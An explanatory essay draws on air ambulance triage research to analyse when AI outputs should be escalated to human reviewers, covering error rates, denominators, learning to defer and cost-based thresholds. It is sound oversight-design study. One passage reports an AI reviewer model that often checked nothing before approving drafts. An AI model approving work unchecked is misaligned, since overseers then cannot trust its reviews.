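# When an AI system should call in a human reviewer: over-triage, under-triage and the lessons of air ambulance dispatch

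## The two errors of triage and how they are counted

Triage means sorting cases by how much help each one needs, and it matters when there isn't enough of the best help for everyone. Under-triage is when a case that needs the higher level of response doesn't get it, and over-triage is when a case gets that response without needing it. In air ambulance dispatch, sending only an ordinary ambulance crew to a motorcyclist with a torn artery is under-triage, and sending a doctor by helicopter to someone with a sprained wrist is over-triage.

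Organisations that let AI systems draft letters, move money or change files face the same kind of sorting problem. Checking every output uses up most of the labour the system saves, while checking none lets every mistake through. So a human reviews some outputs and the rest take effect without review, and the sorting can go wrong in the same two ways. American ambulance crews have used a written triage guideline since 1976, and trauma researchers have long counted both errors, though in inconsistent ways.

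### What a medical helicopter brings

Helicopter emergency medical services (HEMS) are air ambulance helicopters and their crews. Their obvious advantage is speed, and Danish rules from 2014 give a fair idea of when it matters. Samdal, Thorsen and colleagues (2021) adapted these rules for Norway in *Dispatch accuracy of physician-staffed emergency medical services in trauma care*. A dispatcher should consider a helicopter if the first ground unit would take more than 15 minutes to arrive and the helicopter could arrive at least 10 minutes sooner. A dispatcher should also consider one for a time-critical patient whose journey to a trauma hospital would take more than 30 minutes, if the helicopter would shorten it.

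In the Netherlands, an air ambulance carries a trauma surgeon or an anaesthesiologist, along with a specially trained nurse. Berkeveld, Sierkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of helicopter emergency medical services (HEMS) dispatch cancellations*, report that at the roadside such a team can manage a difficult airway, give blood products, drain or open a chest, and amputate a limb.

The last benefit is direct access to a trauma centre, a hospital with the staff and equipment to treat severe injuries, even when other hospitals are closer. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower in-hospital mortality and 25% lower one-year mortality than those treated at hospitals without a trauma service.

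In practice, a patient can get one of these benefits without the others. Dutch trauma centres are mostly close by, so the helicopter usually carries the doctor and only occasionally the patient. The patient usually goes by road, with the doctor in the ambulance. "Helicopter triage" can therefore mean any of three decisions: which hospital the patient goes to, whether a helicopter team goes to the scene, and whether the patient travels by air. A patient with a bleeding liver who is five minutes' drive from a trauma centre needs to go there but may not need the helicopter team or the flight.

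Different people also make these decisions, using different information. An ambulance crew chooses the hospital after examining the patient, while a dispatcher often sends the helicopter team based on a bystander's phone call.

Studies, or at least their readers, often confuse the three. HealthDay's *Current practice not cost-effective for air medical triage* (2017) summarised two papers published in the same journal on the same day. One measured how often severely injured Dutch patients ended up in the right hospital. The other concerned the Air Medical Prehospital Triage (AMPT) score, a US points system for identifying trauma patients likely to benefit from a helicopter. An error rate from the Dutch paper doesn't measure how well anyone chooses between road and air.

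### What it means to escalate an AI output

Here, escalation means passing an AI output or proposed action to a human reviewer before it takes effect. For example, a drafted letter waits in a queue until a caseworker approves it. A customer-service chatbot holds back its answer about a refund and transfers the conversation to a member of staff. A software agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, asks for permission before deleting a folder.

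The gate selects which outputs to hold for human review. It can be a rule, such as "hold every letter that mentions a debt", or a model that scores each output for its probability of error. A gate that produces scores also has a threshold, the score above which it escalates an output.

Sending a team to the scene is the helicopter decision most like escalating a case to a human reviewer. It brings an expert to the case based on little information, while the ordinary response is already under way. However, the well-known targets for over-triage and under-triage in trauma care were set for the choice of hospital.

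In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant drafts 10,000 replies a day to people who claim welfare benefits, and 200 of them contain errors that a reviewer should correct. Two gates are available for deciding which replies to escalate. Both escalate the same 190 of the 200 wrong replies, but Gate A also escalates 300 of the other 9,800, while Gate B escalates 3,430 of them.

### The two-by-two table

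Every measure of triage comes from a two-by-two table. The columns show whether a case needed the higher response, and the rows show whether the case received it. Here are the tables for both gates.

| | Needed a reviewer | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A: escalated | 190 | 300 | 490 |
| Gate A: not escalated | 10 | 9,500 | 9,510 |
| Gate B: escalated | 190 | 3,430 | 3,620 |
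| Gate B: not escalated | 10 | 6,370 | 6,380 |
| All replies, either gate | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The left-hand column depends on someone being able to determine afterwards which replies needed a reviewer. The test used to determine this is called the reference standard, and the example assumes for now that it is perfect.

The columns give the two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing the higher response that get it, and the under-triage rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of cases not needing the higher response that don't get it, and the over-triage rate is one minus specificity. The top row for each gate gives the positive predictive value, the share of escalated cases that needed the higher response. The base rate, the share of all cases that need the higher response, depends on the workload, so it is the same whichever gate is used.

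| Measure | How to calculate it | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 200 ÷ 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | escalated and needed ÷ all that needed it | 95% | 95% |
| Under-triage rate | 1 − sensitivity | 5% | 5% |
| Specificity | not escalated and not needed ÷ all that did not need it | 97% | 65% |
| Over-triage rate | 1 − specificity | 3% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | escalated and needed ÷ all escalated | 39% | 5% |
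| Share of escalations not needed | 1 − positive predictive value | 61% | 95% |

Gate B is worse because it finds the same errors but interrupts far more good work. Moving the threshold of a single gate, by contrast, reduces one kind of error and increases the other. For example, in *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses ambulance data to estimate the chance that a Dutch patient has severe injuries, and tested it on 29,737 patients from a neighbouring region. With the threshold set for an over-triage rate of 50%, the model would miss 8.7% of the severely injured. Lowering the over-triage rate to 35% would raise the misses to 14.8%.

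### The trauma targets

The best-known targets come from the American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) sets a goal of less than 5% under-triage and puts acceptable over-triage at 25 to 35%. People usually shorten this to "at most 5% and at most 35%".

The College deliberately set a looser target for over-triage than for under-triage. A severely injured patient taken to the wrong hospital may die because of the delay, while a lightly injured patient taken to a trauma centre comes to little medical harm and mainly uses up the centre's money and attention. The College therefore accepts a good deal of over-triage to avoid under-triage. The exception is a disaster, when patients who don't need a trauma centre compete with dying patients for the same surgeons. Over-triage can then itself cause deaths, so the College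 wants it kept to a minimum. The 35% allowance for over-triage thus depends on the trauma centre having spare capacity.

Even the well-known 5% figure is less firm than it seems. It applies when "major trauma" means an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more, on a standard scale that adds up the damage to different parts of the body. If one counts only patients who died of potentially preventable causes after going to a hospital that was not a trauma centre, the American College of Surgeons asks for 1% or less. The College's later *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) requires centres to review the over- and under-triage rates of their trauma team call-outs, but the standard that sets this requirement gives no percentage.

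The 2014 chapter is about where ambulances should take patients, and its worked grid is about which patients get the full trauma team on arrival. Helicopter services adopted the College's figures anyway because they had none of their own. Berkeveld and colleagues cite the 5% and the 35% but note that the College's trade-off concerns the in-hospital setting, and suggest only that something similar "might apply" to helicopters. Samdal and colleagues measure Norwegian physician teams against the same figures, just after remarking that there is no consensus on acceptable levels. In the East of England, *Nine golden codes* looked for emergency-call categories that predict a real need for a helicopter. It chose a cut-off with at most 30% over-triage and found that this fell within the College's band "by happenstance".

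Dami, Golay and colleagues (2015), in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, studied ambulance dispatch in the Swiss canton of Vaud. They quote looser figures from the College's trauma committee, 5 to 10% for under-triage and 30 to 50% for over-triage, but say that dispatch has no agreed equivalent. This seems more careful than applying the College's figures to dispatch, because none of the studies that do so shows that sending a team to a roadside has the same consequences, or the same mix of patients, as choosing a hospital.

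### Thirty-five per cent of what

An over-triage percentage is unclear unless its denominator is given. The College's 2014 text divides the number of patients taken to the trauma centre unnecessarily by the number of all patients taken there, which gives 1 minus the positive predictive value. The systematic review *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022) quotes the College's range but defines over-triage as 1 minus specificity, which divides by all patients without severe injuries. Newgard and colleagues, in the current US field triage guideline, also describe over-triage as a percentage of less injured patients and give the same 35% figure.

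The change of denominator makes a large difference to the benefits office. Gate A's 300 needless escalations are 3% of the 9,800 good replies but 61% of the 490 escalations. If the 35% limit applies to good replies, the office may needlessly send reviewers up to 3,430 drafts a day. If it applies to escalations, and the gate still catches 190 errors, the limit is about 102 drafts. Both gates pass under the newer definition but fail under the College's own.

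The over-triage rates of real services change just as much when the denominator changes. The Swiss, Norwegian and Dutch studies in the table below each give enough data to fill both columns, but each calls only one of the two figures over-triage.

| | Share of cases not needing it that got it | Share of responses not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 3% | 61% |
| Gate B | 35% | 95% |
| Ambulances with lights and siren, Vaud (Dami and colleagues) | 52% | 78% |
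| Physician teams, south-east Norway (Samdal and colleagues) | 10–11% | 74–80% |
| Patients taken to higher-level trauma centres, Brabant (Gulickx and colleagues) | 25% | 93% |

The Norwegian teams look wasteful in one column and restrained in the other, and both impressions are accurate. Dispatchers there sent a physician team to only about one in ten of the incidents that did not warrant one. But there were over 17,000 such incidents in the year and at most 1,304 that did warrant a team, so most of the flights and drives were unnecessary.

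Dividing by responses is practical because computing specificity requires a count of the people with minor injuries who never triggered a response, and a hospital may have no clean record of them. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* defends the choice on the grounds that this group is large and hard to define, and that including it would distort the rate because hardly anyone considers calling a trauma team for its members. Software that logs every draft can easily count its total. The number of unescalated drafts that were wrong is still unknown, but with a base rate near 2%, that uncertainty barely changes a denominator of 9,800.

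Under-triage is also calculated in two ways, and there the consequences are worse. A Swedish multicentre study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, found that triage had missed 47 of 163 severely injured patients, or 28.8%. The "matrix method", the grid from the College's manual, divides the missed patients by everyone who did not get the top-level response. There were 421 such patients, which gives a rate of 11.2%. The same change of denominator lowers the Vaud dispatchers' under-triage from 14% to 4.6%, just within the College's 5% limit.

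This way of counting makes under-triage look low in any service whose cases are mostly minor. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children of whom only 0.07% died in hospital, notes that criticism of the matrix and uses the plain false-negative rate instead. If the benefits office switched off its gate and escalated none of its 10,000 drafts, all 200 wrong replies would go out. Under-triage by the matrix method would still be only 2%, well within the 5% target.

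(A few studies divide both errors by what the service sent. A Japanese one from 2026, *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, counts under-triage as a share of the patients who went by ground ambulance. And definitions of need shift the numbers as well: *Helicopter Emergency Medical Services (HEMS) over-triage and the financial implications* puts over-triage in New South Wales anywhere from 17% to 51%, depending on the definition.)

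### Why a target does not travel

The reading most favourable to Gate B is that both targets refer to the columns of the table. Gate B then meets them exactly, with 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Its reviewers open 3,620 drafts a day, more than a third of everything the assistant writes, and find something to correct in 190 of them, or about one in nineteen.

The same two error rates would look much better in a trauma service. In the Dutch hospital-choice study that HealthDay summarised, 8.8% of 4,950 patients had severe injuries. If Gate B's rates applied to 10,000 such patients, the trauma centre would receive 836 of the 880 with severe injuries and 3,192 of the 9,120 others. Of those 4,028 patients, 21% would need to be there. This share is higher than the benefits office's because a smaller proportion of the office's cases need a reviewer.

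The general relation is short enough to write out:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (over-triage rate × (1 − base rate))]

For Gate B this is 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.343), or 5%. When the base rate is small, the second term in the denominator is close to the over-triage rate and much larger than the first. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since catching all 200 errors would raise Gate B's figure only from 5.2% to 5.5%. To give its reviewers the one-in-five yield of the Dutch example while still catching 190 errors, the benefits office would need an over-triage rate of about 7%, a fifth of the maximum under the trauma target.

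The 8.8% base rate depends on which patients are counted. That study included only patients whom ambulances had carried at the highest priority. Gulickx and colleagues included all adult trauma patients transported by the ambulance services of two regions, at any level of urgency, and the base rate fell to 3.1% in Utrecht and 2.4% in Brabant. The Brabant figures closely resemble Gate B. The over-triage rate there was 24.9%, well within the target on the newer reading, but 12,379 of the 13,246 patients who arrived at higher-level centres did not have severe injuries. An AI team can produce the same effect without changing its gate if it starts counting trivial acknowledgements as "replies".

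The 2011 panel for the US guideline added a new warning sign if at least 20% of the patients who showed it turned out to have serious injuries. Newgard and colleagues, on the panel that followed, dropped that test because this percentage, the positive predictive value, depends on how common serious injury is in the population studied, so values from different studies are hard to compare. They instead used measures built from sensitivity and specificity, which they describe as free of that influence. This is mathematically correct but a little optimistic in practice, because sensitivity can also change between populations. When Gulickx and colleagues moved their model from Brabant to Utrecht and held specificity at 65%, sensitivity fell from 89.5% to 85.2%. Some of that drop is the usual loss when a model is used on data it didn't learn from, but the same loss will occur with a gate bought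 from a vendor.

So the benefits office cannot adopt "5 and 35" as a standard of good escalation, whichever denominator it uses. The percentages describe a trade-off that made sense for people choosing hospitals, given their share of severe injuries and their spare beds. Even the under-triage figure, which looks transferable, means something different at the benefits office. Five per cent under-triage is 44 missed patients among 10,000 at the Dutch base rate, and 10 uncorrected letters at the benefits office. A letter that wrongly stops someone's rent money is also a different kind of harm from a ruptured spleen in the wrong hospital.

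## Deciding which cases needed a reviewer

The benefits office example puts 200 replies in the "needed a reviewer" column by assuming they are wrong. A real office would have to decide which replies belong there, and all its error rates would depend on that decision. Trauma researchers have several rules for deciding which patients belong in the equivalent column, and these rules often classify the same patient differently.

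### Severity, resources and death

The most common rule is an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more. To calculate the score, a trained coder grades each injury, then adds the squares of the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured regions of the body. Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, trace the cut-off to a large American study in which patients scoring above 15 had a risk of death of at least 10%.

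The Injury Severity Score counts only the worst injury in each body region, so a patient with two grade 3 injuries in the chest scores 9 and doesn't qualify as severely injured. The New Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the three worst injuries wherever they are, so the same patient scores 18 and does qualify. Hønsi, Dehli and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, applied both scores at one hospital. The trauma team had failed to meet 15% of the severely injured by the older score and 18% by the newer one. The newer score added 15 missed patients, of whom six had organ failure and four died within 30 days. Of the 16 missed patients who qualified under the older score, one died. The missed patients whom the older score rated as less severely injured died more often, which is the opposite of what a severity scale should show, but with so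 few patients this could be chance.

Another approach is to look at the treatment the patient went on to receive. Waalwijk, Lokerman and colleagues (2021), in *Priority accuracy by dispatch centers and Emergency Medical Services professionals*, counted Dutch patients as needing specialised care if they were given a breathing tube before reaching hospital, had an emergency intervention within 24 hours, went from the emergency department to intensive care, or died within 24 hours. By this standard, among 114,459 patients, ambulances took 30.3% of those in need to a lower-level hospital, compared with 25.5% when need was defined by the injury score. Over-triage was about 20% either way, because a few hundred patients barely change a group of more than 110,000.

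Individual patients can change category even when the overall rates barely change. In the Swedish study *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 102 patients counted as over-triaged because their injury scores were low, but 21 of them needed an emergency intervention. Of those 21, 14 had penetrating wounds above the elbow or knee. A stab wound can need a surgeon at once and still score low because it damages only one region of the body. Nor did a high score always mean that a patient needed an emergency intervention. Only about one in ten of the severely injured patients whom triage had missed needed one, compared with half of those it had caught.

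Resource use is a flawed measure of need because it records what doctors did. A hospital with empty intensive care beds will probably admit more borderline patients to them, and each admission then counts as proof of need. Lossius and colleagues warn that such criteria tie a definition to one system.

Death is harder to dispute, but it is an odd standard because it counts patients with unsurvivable injuries as having needed the surgeons and patients the surgeons saved as not having needed them. Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions, some of which included death, to the same 1,384 Norwegian patients and trauma team call-outs. Five of the eight are enough to show the effect of changing the definition.

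| Who counts as needing the trauma team | Patients | Under-triage rate | Share of call-outs not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, or had a penetrating wound to the head, trunk or upper part of a limb | 132 | 12.9% | 89.4% |
| Any of the above, or heavy use of intensive care | 313 | 15.3% | 75.7% |
| Injury Severity Score above 15 | 470 | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| New Injury Severity Score above 15 | 585 | 28.4% | 61.5% |
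| New Injury Severity Score above 15, or any of the other criteria | 641 | 27.8% | 57.5% |

The hospital can halve its reported under-triage rate by using the definition in the top row, without changing how it treats any patient. The definitions that include an injury score gave broadly similar results, and Lossius and colleagues recommend the newer score partly for that reason. But an AI team that counts only the errors that led to a formal complaint is using a definition like the one in the top row, and will record few misses and a great many needless escalations.

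### Who gains from the flight

All these standards describe how badly hurt a patient is, but they don't show whether a helicopter would have changed the outcome. Brown, Gestring and colleagues (2016) designed the AMPT score to address this in *Development and Validation of the Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score*. Using the records of 2,086,137 American patients taken from the scene by air or by road, they ran regressions to test whether patients who met each existing triage criterion survived more often if they flew. They gave points only to criteria that passed this test, because a sign that predicts death equally well in a helicopter and in an ambulance doesn't help in choosing between them.

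EM Daily's *The AMPT Score*, a hospital teaching page, gives the points:

| Finding at the scene | Points |
|---|---|
| Score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15 | 1 |
| Fewer than 10 or more than 29 breaths a minute | 1 |
| Unstable fractures of the chest wall | 1 |
| Suspected blood or air around a lung | 1 |
| Paralysis | 1 |
| Injuries to more than two regions of the body | 1 |
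| Any physiological criterion plus any anatomical criterion from the national triage guideline | 2 |

The crew should consider a helicopter if the patient scores two points or more. The score leaves out distance, traffic, weather and whether a helicopter is available, so EM Daily warns against using it alone.

In the part of the national data that the developers had held back, patients with at least two points had 28% higher odds of survival if they flew. Below two points, flying made no significant difference. In 2017, Brown, Gestring and colleagues ran a stronger test on different data in *External validation of the Air Medical Prehospital Triage score*, applying the score to 222,827 patients in Pennsylvania's trauma registry. Their criteria for successful validation were that flying went with better survival above the cut-off and made no difference below it, and the results met both. Above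 the cut-off, patients who flew had a 6.7% higher relative probability of survival. If 80 in every 100 such patients would survive by road, about 85 would survive by air. Below the cut-off, the relative risk was 1.004, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.999 to 1.009.

"No difference" needs a little care here. In a group where nearly everyone survives, a relative risk of 1.009 would still mean up to nine extra survivors per thousand flights. A bigger worry is that nobody assigned these patients to air or road at random. The researchers adjusted for injuries, vital signs and treatment, but a crew may call for a helicopter for reasons that no registry records. (Others have since studied whether flying by the score is worth the money and, in *Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026), whether it narrows racial gaps in who flies.)

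The same score looks poor when it is again judged by resource use. In *Validation of Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score in Determining Resource Utilization*, Webb, Burton and colleagues (2024) examined 244 patients brought by helicopter to two top-level trauma centres. Measured by intensive care, early surgery, blood products, severe injury or death, the AMPT score had an under-triage rate of 63.5%, against 20.2% for the ordinary national criteria. But it flagged only 13.5% of the patients who met none of those measures, while the national criteria flagged 59.6%.

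Webb and colleagues conclude that a better tool is needed. They may be right, but these figures can't show that the score fails to identify the patients who benefit from going by air. A patient can need an operation within 24 hours and do just as well after arriving by road. Sending that patient by road counts as a miss under the resource standard but as a correct decision under the benefit standard.

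The benefit of flying also depends on how much time it saves. *How many minutes matter* (2025), a study of 280,271 Pennsylvania patients that the physician Joshua Belfer has summarised, estimated how long each journey would have taken by the other means of transport. It then identified the smallest time saving at which flying was associated with better survival. This was 13 minutes (17 in a sensitivity analysis) for patients who met the national guideline's physiological or anatomical criteria, and 23 minutes for those who met the AMPT criteria. Patients who met neither set of criteria did no better by air, however much time the flight saved.

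I would be a mistake to treat 13 and 23 as exact.

Both results are barely statistically significant. It is odd that the AMPT patients needed the larger saving to show a benefit, since the score selects them because they gain from flying. Perhaps fewer patients met the AMPT criteria, so a benefit had to be bigger to be detected.

Some patients seem to benefit from flying even when it saves no time. *Speed is not everything* (Chen, Gestring and colleagues, 2018) matched 8,307 patients who flew with similar patients who went by road and reached hospital sooner. The flights took a median of 13 minutes longer, but patients with an abnormal breathing rate had 2.4 times the odds of survival if they flew, and those with blood or air around a lung had 2.3 times the odds. Deeply unconscious patients also benefited, while patients with none of these signs did not. Helicopter crews can treat such conditions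 on the spot, so the benefit probably came from the crew. A single threshold in minutes therefore doesn't distinguish patients who need to reach hospital quickly from those who need the crew's treatment.

Despite this work, the field still had no standard definition of who needs a helicopter. In *Establishing a Consensus-Based Definition of Air Medical Transport Need for Rural Patients*, Brown, Cash and colleagues (2026) had 32 specialists vote on 66 candidate criteria over four rounds. The panel settled on 18 patient factors, six urgent treatments, three features of the local system and seven combinations. Nobody has yet checked these criteria against patients' survival.

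### Risky outputs and improvable ones

The benefits office could copy any of these standards by counting replies with serious errors, replies that reviewers changed, or replies that led to an appeal. Changed replies are easy to count because the software already logs them, but they have the same weakness as intensive care admissions, because a reviewer who likes rewording things will make replies count as needing review just by rewording them. The equivalent of the AMPT approach would be to count the replies that a reviewer would have improved.

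Gates usually select cases by risk instead. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes this as the standard arrangement for software agents. Risky outputs are often the ones a reviewer would improve, but some are not, and some low-risk outputs would benefit from review. A reply may depend on an ambiguous regulation that the caseworker understands no better than the assistant does, so review adds only delay. Another reply may be very probably right, yet contain a slip that any caseworker would fix in seconds.

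Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that builds expected improvement into the gate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it through work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Developers train such a system on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the human's answer. One part of the system learns to answer cases, and another part, the rejector, learns which cases to hand over. The training minimises the errors of human and machine together:

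team error = share of all cases that the AI keeps and gets wrong + share of all cases that it hands over and the human gets wrong

If human time costs nothing, the best rule is to hand over case x whenever

P(human right | x) > P(AI right | x)

An ordinary confidence gate uses only the assistant's estimated chance of being right, and escalates a case when that falls below a threshold. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of being right about a disputed overpayment and the caseworker has 65%, while for a change of address the assistant has 95% and the caseworker 99%. A gate set at 80% escalates the overpayment and leaves the change of address to the assistant. Learning to defer compares the two chances, so it leaves the overpayment to the assistant and escalates the change of address, which makes an error less likely in both cases.

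In practice, developers also penalize a system for using a human's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) counted each consultation as a twentieth of an error, in an experiment on small photographs that people had labelled. The researchers sorted the human labels into three groups, treated each group as an expert and added noise so that the experts differed in accuracy. The system learned to label some photographs itself and send others to the more suitable experts. This is encouraging, but the photographs had known right answers, which a benefits dispute may lack.

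Handing a case over completely can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine has one piece of evidence and the human has another. Each alone is right half the time, so the team is right half the time however the system divides the cases. A predictor that combined both pieces would do better.

Escalation at the benefits office lies in between, because the caseworker sees the assistant's draft. The office therefore needs to estimate the chance that a reply is right after review, which isn't the same as the chance that the caseworker would have got it right alone. The chance after review could be higher if the caseworker adds something the assistant lacked, or lower if a fluent draft leads the caseworker to drop a correct doubt. It can also change over time, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

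### When reviewers disagree

Whichever standard the office picks, two people may apply it differently. Turan tested this in June 2026 with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most were deliberately hard: 54 were ambiguous, 23 disguised something dangerous and 16 looked more dangerous than they were. A cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance each labelled every action as safe, needing approval or to be blocked.

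The reviewers were language models playing those roles. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either of them.

The two reviewers disagreed enough to change a gate's measured error rate. Of the 125 actions, the pragmatic reviewer judged that 38 needed a person and the cautious reviewer judged that 80 did, so the base rate was either 30% or 64%. A gate that escalated exactly the cautious reviewer's 80 actions would have no errors by that reviewer's labels, but at least 42 of its escalations would be needless by the pragmatic reviewer's.

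Turan concludes that risk of this kind has no single correct label. The experiment gives only modest support for that, since the models were told to have different attitudes, which explains at least part of their disagreement. Real reviewers with shared training might agree more, or they might disagree in ways that nobody thought to write into a prompt. Turan calls the roles a stand-in for human annotators and exempts fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as bank fraud. The exemption should also cover some benefits letters, because anyone with the file can check whether a payment figure is right, though not whether a letter is too harsh.

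Reviewers can differ in how many faults they mark. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five employees reviewed AI-generated video advertisements for faults. Without AI findings on screen, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than another. When shown an AI judge's findings, the reviewer who had marked fewer scenes marked 59% of scenes on shared advertisements, close to the 64% that colleagues marked. The findings may have helped that reviewer see real faults, or they may have led everyone to copy the same source, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

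### Whether review improves the output

Trauma services can use severity to estimate how much a patient will benefit because they have measured the benefit separately. For example, seriously injured patients are less likely to die at top-level trauma centres. UPMC's *Helicopter Transport of Severely Injured Patients Directly to Trauma Center Saves Lives* (2023) reports that patients flown straight to a trauma centre had nearly twice the odds of survival of those driven to an ordinary hospital first and then flown on.

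The evidence for helicopter teams at the scene is less direct. In early 2026 BMJ Group reported on an air ambulance service in south-east England, where 85% of trauma patients survived for 30 days, compared with the 81% predicted by a statistical model. The researchers caution that this comparison with a prediction doesn't prove that the crews caused the difference. Still, the result agrees with the others, and a severely injured patient can expect to do better with a trauma surgeon than without one. The same can't be assumed when an AI system sends a doubtful draft to a reviewer, who may be no better than the AI model.

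*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate reviewers are. People checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant than without one, a relative gain of 6%. That implies they judged only about 88% of requirements correctly without it, even though the check was structured. But this gain doesn't show how much human reviewers would improve an AI's decisions, which is what the benefits office needs to know.

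*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares the two more directly, though in a different kind of work. Forty-five scientists rated human and AI reviewers' comments on papers from Nature-family journals. The top-rated human's comments were correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 points more often than those of three AI reviewers. When comments also had to be important and well supported, GPT-5.2, now an old model, scored higher than the top-rated human. All three AI reviewers beat the lowest-rated human by at least 14 points. An office that escalates cases to a human may get a reviewer like the top-rated one or the lowest-rated one, depending on who is on shift.

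A review can fail because the reviewer misses the error or corrects it badly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) separates these two failures, though its reviewer was an AI model.

The model reviewed financial briefs that another model had drafted, and in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything. All 20 times it looked up the line that exposed a wrong figure, it fixed the figure. The experiment can't establish whether people behave similarly, but if they do, the main danger is a reviewer who approves work without checking it.

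None of these studies measures how often human reviewers correct a wrong draft or how often they spoil a good one. These are the two rates that matter most to the benefits office, and planners have to assume them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food benefits programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. Failed corrections still use up the reviewer's time. When the simulation combines AI flags with ordinary review, a failed correction also leaves the error in place, because a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards.

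The benefits office can use the same 80% for the share of wrong drafts its reviewers correct, and guess that they spoil 5% of the good drafts they open. Under either gate, reviewers open 190 wrong drafts a day and correct 152. Under Gate A they also open 300 good drafts and spoil 15, so review prevents a net 137 wrong letters a day. Under Gate B they open 3,430 good drafts and spoil about 172, so the office sends out about 20 more wrong letters a day than it would with no reviewers.

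Gate B does net harm if reviewers spoil more than about 4.4% of good drafts, and Gate A does if they spoil more than about 51%. This assumes that a spoiled letter is as bad as an uncorrected one, which may not be true. The office can measure both rates by keeping the original and reviewed versions of a random sample of escalated drafts. Experienced caseworkers with the full file can then mark each version right or wrong without knowing which is which.

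## Pricing the two errors and deriving a threshold

Once the benefits office knows how often its reviewers correct drafts and how often they spoil them, it can work out which drafts are worth reviewing. To do that, it needs a price for a review and a price for an error that nobody corrects.

### The basic rule

Suppose a review costs $4, mostly in a caseworker's time, and a wrong letter costs $100 in repeat calls, corrected payments and trouble for the claimant. Assume for now that reviewers correct every error they are sent. If a draft has probability p of being wrong, sending it out unreviewed costs p × $100 on average, while reviewing it costs $4 whatever p is. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

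p > cost of a review ÷ cost of an uncorrected error

If a review costs $4 and a missed error costs $100, the threshold for review is a 4% chance of error (4 ÷ 100). Reviewing a draft with a 10% chance of error saves $6 on average, and reviewing one with a 1% chance loses $3 on average.

The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he worked out how errors trade off against rejections. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine declines to name a character when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold set by the costs of an error and a rejection. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) restate the rule for AI agents in *Act or Escalate?*. Their agent escalates when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost, which is 96% at the benefits office. They prove that this threshold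 minimizes expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

They also prove that a constant bias in those probabilities raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Suppose the assistant overstates its chance of being right by three percentage points. A gate set at 96% then lets through drafts that are only 93% likely to be right, so the office accepts an expected loss of $7 to save $4. If the assistant understates its chance by three points, the gate escalates drafts with as little as a 1% chance of error, and the office pays $4 to avoid an expected loss of $1.

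A small bias in the assistant's confidence costs the benefits office little, because the drafts it misplaces are close to break-even. Sending out a draft with a 4.5% chance of error unreviewed costs an extra 50 cents on average. If drafts were spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the bias would roughly quadruple the loss. The office's drafts probably aren't spread evenly, because with only 2% of them wrong, far more are likely to have a 1 to 4% chance of error than a 4 to 7% chance. An underconfident assistant would therefore waste more money than an equally overconfident one.

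### Reviewers who miss errors and make new ones

If reviewers correct only 60% of the wrong drafts they open, each review prevents p × 0.60 × $100 of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 0.04 ÷ 0.60, or 6.7%. A draft with a 5% chance of error is then no longer worth reviewing, though it would be if reviewers corrected every wrong draft.

Reviewers also spoil some correct drafts. Suppose they spoil 2% of them, and a spoiled letter does the same $100 of damage as any other wrong one. In units of the error cost, review pays when

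0.60p − 0.02(1 − p) > 0.04

Solving for p gives (0.04 + 0.02) ÷ (0.60 + 0.02), or 9.7%. The general form is

threshold = (review cost ÷ error cost + spoil rate) ÷ (correction rate + spoil rate)

If reviewers correct 80% of wrong drafts but spoil 5% of good ones, the rates assumed earlier for this office, the threshold is 10.6%. They should be sent fewer cases than the reviewers who correct 60%, even though they catch more errors, because they spoil more good drafts.

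The table shows how the threshold moves with the price of an error when a review costs $4.

| Cost of an uncorrected error | Perfect reviewer | Corrects 60% | Corrects 60%, spoils 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8.0% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| $100 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
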